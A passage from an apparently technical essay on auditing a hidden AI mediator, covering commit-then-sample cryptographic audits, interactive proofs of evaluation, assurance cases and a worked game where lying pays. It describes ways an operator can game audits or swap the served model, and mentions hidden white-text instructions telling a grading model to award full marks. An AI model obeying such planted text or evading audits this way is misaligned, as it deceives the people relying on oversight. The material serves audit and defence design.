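A proof about a fixed dataset can fully describe how the mediator handled last year's disputes, but it applies to next year's only if there is reason to expect the mediator to treat them the same way.

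### Why the commitment must come before the sample

Cryptographic audits often prove something about a fixed dataset. Luck and colleagues found that a model can have a valid certificate of over 99 percent accuracy on the audit data and still score under 30 percent on fresh data from the same source. The cryptography works as intended, because the certificate covers only the audit data. Luck and colleagues examined nine published systems for certifying models and judged six at least partly vulnerable to this problem.

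Their remedy is to test the model on data that is independent of both the model and its training data. The audit has three steps:

1. The operator commits to the model.
2. The auditor draws the test cases at random and sends them to the operator.
3. The operator proves in zero knowledge that the committed model meets the required standard on those cases.

The order of the first two steps matters because the strength of the evidence comes from the random draw. Suppose a mediator gives advice that a side would gain by disobeying in 30 percent of disputes. If the auditor draws 20 disputes after the commitment, the chance that none of them shows this fault is 0.7^20, or about 1 in 1,250. This calculation assumes that the rule is fixed and the disputes are random. It no longer applies if the operator already knows the disputes when she chooses her weights, and a perfect score on those 20 is then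 little evidence about any others.

Luck and colleagues calculate what the auditor can conclude when she uses the correct order. Let t be the failure rate that the operator claims not to exceed, n the number of test cases and δ a margin for sampling error. The operator passes if she proves that the failure rate in the sample is at most t + δ. Two kinds of mistake are then possible, and each has a probability of at most 2e^(−2nδ²):

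- A model with a true failure rate of t or less fails the audit.
- A model with a true failure rate above t + 2δ passes it.

Suppose an operator claims that the order of the letters decides at most 1 percent of disputes.

| Test cases | Margin δ | Highest rate allowed in the sample | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 3% | The true rate is at most 5% |
| 40,000 | 0.01 | 2% | The true rate is at most 3% |

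In both rows, the probability of each mistake is below 0.1 percent. But even with 40,000 cases, the audit supports a weaker claim than the operator made. She should announce the figure in the last column.

The need for independence rules out public benchmarks, because the operator can look at them before she commits. An auditor also can't reuse a private test set if operators learn much of it during each audit. Luck and colleagues found that even partial knowledge of the test data can make a certificate misleading, so an auditor needs a continuing supply of fresh cases.

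The auditor should also record failed attempts. If a bad model passes one audit in a thousand, an operator who submits a thousand different bad models has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one certified. A participant who sees only the successful audit cannot tell how many attempts failed before it.

Another way to avoid the problem is to keep checking the model while it is in use. Luck and colleagues put FairProof in this category, along with a system for certifying group fairness from researchers who also worked on OATH, but they point out that such proofs still cover only the chosen test data or the queries that clients have already sent.

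Drawing fresh test cases doesn't solve the problem for every claim. For example, an operator might say that she trained her mediator in a way that protects the privacy of people in past disputes. A proof of this claim has to refer to the training data, which the operator chooses herself. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign her own record, so that the operator could prove the records came from real, distinct people, but they leave the details to future work.

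### Letting the operator do most of the testing

An audit with 10,000 cases can be expensive, especially if people have to judge the outputs. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) describes protocols that shift most of this work to the operator without requiring the auditor to trust her. The protocols handle claims about frequencies, such as how often a model makes a mistake or how often swapping two letters changes its verdict.

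The simplest version works as follows:

1. The auditor draws a sample of disputes and sends it to the operator.
2. The operator evaluates every dispute and returns all the answers.
3. The auditor checks that the answers agree with the rate the operator claimed.
4. The auditor picks a few disputes at random and evaluates them herself.

For example, suppose the operator claims that the order of the letters decides 2 percent of disputes, but in a sample of 3,000 the true figure is 7 percent. To make the answers match her claim, she has to falsify 150 of them, or 5 percent of the sample. If the auditor checks 90 answers at random, the chance that all 90 are true is about 0.95^90, or 1 percent. The operator must send all 3,000 answers before she learns which ones the auditor will check. Otherwise she could answer those honestly and falsify only the others.

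More generally, let g be the gap between the largest error in the claimed rate that the auditor will accept and the smallest error she wants to be sure of catching. The operator evaluates on the order of 1/g² cases and the auditor on the order of 1/g, so halving the gap quadruples the operator's work and doubles the auditor's.

The auditor still has to collect the whole sample to use real disputes. Couteau and colleagues prove that, unless the rate is close to 0 or 1, no exchange of messages with the operator can reduce the number of fresh samples she needs below the order of 1/g². The saving is therefore greatest when disputes are easy to collect but hard to evaluate.

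Artificial disputes are cheaper. The parties can agree on a public program that generates them from random numbers, and take those numbers from a source that neither controls, such as a lottery draw held after the operator has fixed the model. Everyone can then reproduce the same test set. The operator evaluates it once, and any number of auditors can check her answers. To test k claims with a probability of at most δ that the sample is misleading for any of them, the test set needs

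m ≥ 8 · ln(2k/δ) / g²

cases. With the three claims in the sample announcement, a gap of 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 15,300 disputes. The parties must agree on the exact claims before the draw.

The result then describes artificial disputes, and it applies to real ones only as far as the generator imitates them well, which the protocol doesn't check. Couteau and colleagues note that claims about small groups are particularly sensitive to differences between generated and real disputes, so an audit on generated letters could easily miss a bias against an uncommon kind of claimant.

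The operator's human judges and the auditor's may also honestly disagree. If they give opposite answers in 2 percent of disputes, the protocol for this case requires a gap of more than 4 percentage points. With a smaller gap, the auditor may not be able to tell honest disagreement from a false claim.

Couteau and colleagues assume that the model stays fixed throughout the audit, and they consider linking their protocols to cryptographic proofs one of the most important next steps. Such proofs could enforce this assumption for a hidden mediator if the operator committed to the weights before the auditor drew the disputes, then attached execution proofs to the answers the auditor chose to check.

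Swapping the letters requires two runs per dispute, so checking 90 disputes would take 180 execution proofs, compared with 6,000 for the full sample. At 16 minutes per proof (the earlier estimate for zkLLM and a model with 32 billion weights), the proofs would take the operator two days instead of more than two months.

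## Putting the evidence for one mediator together

To show that a system such as a railway is safe, engineers write an assurance case, a document that sets out their claims and the reasons to believe them. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) lists the parts: claims such as "The train is safe", evidence, arguments that connect the evidence to the claims, and defeaters, which are doubts about any of these. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for the method, recommends actively looking for defeaters and recording the answers, to counter confirmation bias. Someone judging a mediator can organise the evidence the same way.

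### A file for one mediator

Suppose an operator offers a mediator for the Yield/Go game. Both sides accept that each gets 6 from a compromise, 2 from yielding while the other goes, and 0 from a clash, with one unit worth £10,000. Each side privately reports x, its payoff from going while the other yields, in steps of 0.1 from 6 to 8. A small secret network turns the two reports into probabilities for the outcomes. The operator trained it to find the highest average payoffs compatible with obedience, and she makes the sample announcement from earlier about obedience, honest reporting and equal treatment.

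The public program f runs the network with the sides in both orders and averages the results, which makes the rule neutral. It then tests whether the average is obedient. If the average passes, the program draws the recommendations from it. Otherwise the program draws them from rule A, which gives (Yield, Yield), (Yield, Go) and (Go, Yield) probability 1/3 each and is obedient for every x up to 8.

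The parties set the tolerance ε at 0.05, or £500. This limits what a side can gain by disobeying advice it has seen or by misreporting. A tolerance of zero would be impractical because the best rule is only just obedient, and Marris and colleagues expect some violations when an approximate solver is used to find an equilibrium of that kind. For two reports of 7, the ideal probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. If the program computes 0.51, 0.245 and 0.245, a side that sees "Yield" gains about 0.03 by going, so the advice passes. With 0.52, 0.24 and 0.24, the gain is just over 0.05 and the program switches to rule A.

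| Claim | Evidence | Who checks it | What it covers | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The committed rule ran | An execution proof for each session | Both sides, on their own computers | The reports, seed and advice in that session | That nobody leaked the reports or the advice |
| Obedience within 0.05 | A test inside the program | An independent programmer reads the program, and both sides verify the proof | Every session with a valid proof | That the reported payoffs are true |
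| No gain above 0.05 from misreporting | The distributions for all 441 pairs of reports, with proofs | An auditor | Every permitted pair of reports | **The claim fails:** a side can gain up to 4 |
| Neutrality | The averaging step in the program | An independent programmer | Every permitted pair of reports | That the operator has no stake in the outcome |
| Payoffs correctly captured | Signed answers to test questions | The two sides and an independent game theorist | What each side said it wanted on that day | That the answers were honest and still hold |

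Proofs for such a small network take little computing time. In tests by Scaramuzza and colleagues, a network with 7,800 weights took 0.74 seconds to prove and 0.15 seconds to verify on a desktop computer. The program here runs its network twice, so each session would take about 1.5 seconds to prove, and the 441 pairs would take about 11 minutes.

The third column depends on people doing their jobs. In *ZK-SR117*, Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) map the rules for supervising American banks' models to statements that a bank could prove cryptographically. They point out that a signature can show a named reviewer approved a model, but not that she examined it seriously. In their view, approval without serious examination is arguably the main way oversight of bank models fails in practice.

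### The row that fails

When side 1 reports x₁ and side 2 reports x₂, the ideal rule that the network imitates has these probabilities:

- (Yield, Yield): 2 / (x₁ + x₂ − 10)
- (Yield, Go): (x₁ − 6) / (x₁ + x₂ − 10)
- (Go, Yield): (x₂ − 6) / (x₁ + x₂ − 10)

A side with a high x is tempted to go when it sees "Yield". To keep it obeying, the mediator must sometimes tell the other side to go, so that disobeying risks a clash. A side that reports 6 claims not to be tempted, so the mediator never tells the other side to go.

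Suppose x is really 7 for both sides. If both report honestly and follow the advice, each averages 5.25. If side 1 reports 6 instead and still follows the advice, it averages 6.33. If it reports 6 and always goes, it gets 7 every time because side 2 always yields, a gain of 1.75 (£17,500) over being honest and following the advice. The largest gain is 4, when the liar's x is 8 and the other side's is 6. But if both sides misreport and always go, they clash and get nothing.

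The auditor finds the full gain only if she tests lying and disobeying together, as the communication-equilibrium condition requires. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (2026) calls this a double-deviation constraint. For this mediator, she has to check 17,640 combinations of true payoffs, side and lie, which takes very little computation.

The failure also weakens the obedience claim. The program tests obedience using reported payoffs, so if a side with an x of 7 reports 6, the advice to that side can pass the test even though the side would do better to ignore it. The operator therefore cannot withdraw only the claim about misreporting and leave the rest of the file unchanged.

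One remedy is to demand evidence for the reports. *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games* (2022) studies mediators whose participants can send certain messages only if they have the corresponding information, which makes those messages verifiable. A company could attach a contract showing what winning is worth to it, but no document can show how much a side resents giving way.

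Another remedy is to limit how much any one report matters. *Mechanism Design in Large Games* (2012) does this for mediators that can only make suggestions, using a condition called joint differential privacy. As *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (2015) explains, a participant's report may strongly affect her own advice but can only slightly change everyone else's. Since she has little influence over the others, she has little reason to lie.

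*Asymptotically Truthful Equilibrium Selection in Large Congestion Games* (2013) adds up the remaining errors. No participant can gain more than

η + 2Lκ + Lβ + δ

by departing from honest reporting and obedience. Here η is the most that anyone could gain by deviating from the equilibrium that the mediator computes, β is the chance that this computation fails, and L is the largest possible cost to a participant. The privacy parameters κ and δ limit how much one report can change the others' advice. If L is 1, η and κ are 0.01, β is 0.005 and δ is 0.001, the total is 0.036. A navigation service with thousands of drivers might achieve this, but a mediator for two sides has to respond to each report. In the example above, changing one report from 7 to 6 cuts the other side's chance of seeing "Go" from 25 percent to zero.

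The operator's simplest remedy is to stop asking for reports and use rule A every time, so that there is nothing to lie about. When x is 7 for both sides, each then averages 5 instead of 5.25, an average loss of £2,500 per dispute.

### How the pieces must fit together

An operator who keeps the network must make sure that every proof in the file refers to the same commitment c. Otherwise she could prove that one network has a property and then use another. It is easy to leave the proofs unlinked because they come from two slightly different programs. The program for the auditor's 441 proofs outputs distributions, while the program for the session proofs outputs advice. Only c shows that both used the same weights.

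Uddin and colleagues' own system lacks this link. It proves how differently a lending model treats two groups of applicants, and they tested it on 32,768 real mortgage applications. Their software builds the model's weights into the key used to verify proofs and doesn't publish a separate commitment to the weights. An examiner can confirm that a proof matches her key, but she has no independent value to compare with the weights the bank discloses elsewhere. Uddin and colleagues acknowledge this and propose adding a separate commitment.

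Proofs about the committed network also establish nothing about a service that runs without execution proofs, because the provider can keep proving properties of the audited model while serving a different one. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the deployment integrity gap.

The committed program must include everything that happens between a participant's report and her advice. A cleaning step outside the program could turn a report of 7 into a 6 without invalidating any proof. Even honest cleaning can change the result. Uddin and colleagues found that a placeholder code entered in place of an amount had distorted both their proofs and the fairness statistic. They fixed the problem with a published cleaning rule that the bank commits to.

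The evidence for a mediator that reads letters has to cover more steps. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a record for a funding agency that uses a language model to score proposals. The record links the file that the applicant submitted, the cleaned version that the model read, the model, the scoring rubric, the prompt template and the output. The cleaning step also logs any hidden instructions it finds, such as white text that tells the model to award full marks. In a dispute, such a record would let each side check that the mediator read its whole letter and used the agreed prompt.

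Tools complicate this further because their answers come from outside the program. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, specify in public code which outside services their program calls, but leave users to decide whether to trust them. If a mediator looks up property prices, its program should likewise fix the source and record the answer. The proof can then show which price the mediator used, but not that the price was correct.

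Any update voids the earlier property evidence. In Scaramuzza and colleagues' system, the commitment covers the compiled program, the weights and the lookup tables, so changing any of these invalidates all earlier proofs. After retraining the network, the operator would have to produce 441 new proofs, and the auditor would have to repeat her comparisons. The independent programmer's conclusions about f carry over only if f has not changed. The file should therefore list every value of c with the dates it was in use. Bicakci sees a conflict of interest when an agency keeps its own list of approved versions and would prefer an independent body to keep it.

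Finally, the inputs need their own authentication. Each side should sign its report together with the session number and c, and the program should accept only reports with valid signatures from both sides. The operator then can't alter a report or reuse one from an earlier dispute. In a service with many users, she may still be able to invent participants, and Sun and colleagues warn that checking identities is especially hard for software agents. A signature also doesn't show that a number is true, since it only identifies the sender.

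### What a single session cannot reveal

Suppose the operator adopts rule A but secretly tells side 1 what advice side 2 received. When both sides are told "Yield", side 1 now chooses to go, which gets it 7 instead of 6. Its average rises from 5 to 5.33, while side 2's falls from 5 to 3.67. The draw is still correct, so every proof still verifies. Sun and colleagues note that a mediator has an incentive to take bribes when no single participant can produce evidence of cheating.

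A series of disputes can provide some evidence. Under rule A, when one side sees "Yield", the other side should go about half the time. With the leak, the other side goes every time. If an honest mediator told a side to yield in seven disputes, the chance that the other side went in all seven would be 1 in 128. Participants who pool their records can therefore notice a pattern that none of them would see alone.

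The operator can also limit what she can leak by using a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that hides its contents from the machine's operator and signs a record of the software it loaded. Jin and colleagues found that AI agents running in one took 25 to 38 percent longer to respond. Participants also have to trust the processor's manufacturer or the cloud provider, and attackers have broken such protections before.

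Private reports can leak even if everyone is honest. Under the original rule, a side with an x of 7 sees "Go" in 25 percent of disputes if its opponent also reports 7, and in 40 percent if its opponent reports 8. After 100 disputes with the same insurer, it could make a good guess at what the insurer had been reporting. Published test results also reveal a little. Uddin and colleagues calculate that each pass-or-fail result discloses at most one bit, so ten results a quarter disclose at most 40 bits a year. Publishing the measured values would disclose more.

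Repeated use also changes the incentives. Under rule A, a side that always goes gets 4.67 on average against an obedient opponent, 0.33 less than it would get by obeying. But suppose the opponent concludes after six disputes that this side never yields, and gives way from then on. The stubborn side has lost 2 in total by then, but it gains 2 in every further dispute. Sun and colleagues cite research on learning agents that similarly give up immediate rewards to influence which equilibrium the others settle on.

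An obedience proof for one dispute remains valid in all these cases, but it does not cover what the sides could gain over the whole series of disputes. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) classes doubts about the conditions in which people use a system as contextual, and mentions monitoring during operation as one way to manage them. A mediator's operator could record how often participants disobey and how often the same two sides meet.

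### Three remedies compared

An operator can verify the rule once, check every output or replace the neural rule with a legible one.

| Remedy | Cost in this example | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the rule once | About 11 minutes of proving, repeated after every update | Whether obedience, honest reporting and neutrality hold for every permitted pair of reports |
| Check every output | Four inequalities and about 1.5 seconds of proving per session | Obedience in each session, for the reported payoffs |
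| Replace the network with rule A | £2,500 per side in an average dispute when x is 7 for both | Obedience for x between 6 and 8, honest reporting and neutrality, by hand calculation |

Verifying the rule once works here only because so few reports are possible. If each side reported all four of its payoffs, with 21 possible values for each, there would be about 38 billion lists of reports, and the proofs would take about 1,800 years. The per-session check would take no longer than before. Testing may also miss behaviour hidden in a model. This is another reason to check every output, since that check doesn't depend on anyone having found the problem beforehand.

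Legibility alone does not make a rule good, since the three fractions above are legible and still reward lying. But a reader who sees x₁ − 6 in the second fraction can work out within minutes that side 1 should report 6, whereas only a test would reveal the same flaw in a network.

Rule A also makes most of the cryptography unnecessary, since it has no weights or reports to hide. Both sides contribute to the seed. The operator commits to the result and opens the commitment after both sides have acted. Each side can then repeat the draw by hand. For games too varied for a single fixed rule, an exact solver with a published objective is a legible alternative.

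### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish between verifying a system, or checking that it meets its specification, and validating the specification, or checking that it describes what people need. The first four rows of the file cover verification. Those checks can all pass even if the specification contains the wrong payoffs, so the fifth row needs a different kind of evidence.

Rule A makes validation easier because the parties no longer need an exact value for x. A side that sees "Yield" faces an even chance that the other side is yielding or going. The obedience condition therefore comes down to two questions that a participant can answer without any numbers:

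- Would you rather win outright than compromise?
- Would you rather have an even chance of a compromise or of giving way alone, or an even chance of winning outright or of a clash?

A side that answers yes to the first question and picks the first gamble in the second does best by following the advice, as long as the other side follows it too. The answers should determine only whether the operator may offer rule A to these two sides. If they also determined which of several rules the mediator used, they would be reports, and the auditor would have to test whether a side could gain by answering falsely.

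*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a simple way to summarise such a file, as the number of doubts resolved out of the number raised. With rule A, the operator scores four out of seven, because it can resolve the doubts about the draw, obedience for the agreed payoffs, misreporting and neutrality. Three doubts remain open: whether the answers reflect what the sides really want, whether someone will leak the advice, and whether the sides will meet again. The score gives every doubt the same weight, so an operator could improve it by raising and resolving trivial ones. The list of open doubts is more useful to a participant, who has to decide whether she can accept them.

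### Wording the claim

Jin and colleagues' system proves that an AI agent's answer passed through a named public safety filter. They warn that nobody should advertise this as a proof of safety, and their own figures show why: one of the filters caught only 54 percent of the unsafe material in their test. An operator should similarly describe what she has shown, for whom and under what conditions. If she kept the network, she could write:

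> Every recommendation with a valid proof was computed by the network with commitment c from the two signed reports. If both reports were true and the other side follows its advice, you cannot expect to gain more than £500 by ignoring the advice you receive. Swapping the two sides' reports swaps their treatment. You may gain by misreporting your interests. The largest gain in our tests was £40,000.

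Few operators would want to publish the last sentence, and without it the statement would mislead people. With rule A, the operator could write:

> The mediator recommends that both sides yield, that only side 1 yields or that only side 2 yields, each with a probability of one third. These probabilities are the same for both sides, and neither side can change them. In a single dispute, you cannot expect to gain by ignoring the advice if you gave the required answers to our two questions, the other side follows its advice, and neither of you knows what the other was told. You can check the draw once both sides have acted. We have not assessed what you might gain by ignoring the advice if you expect further disputes with the same opponent.
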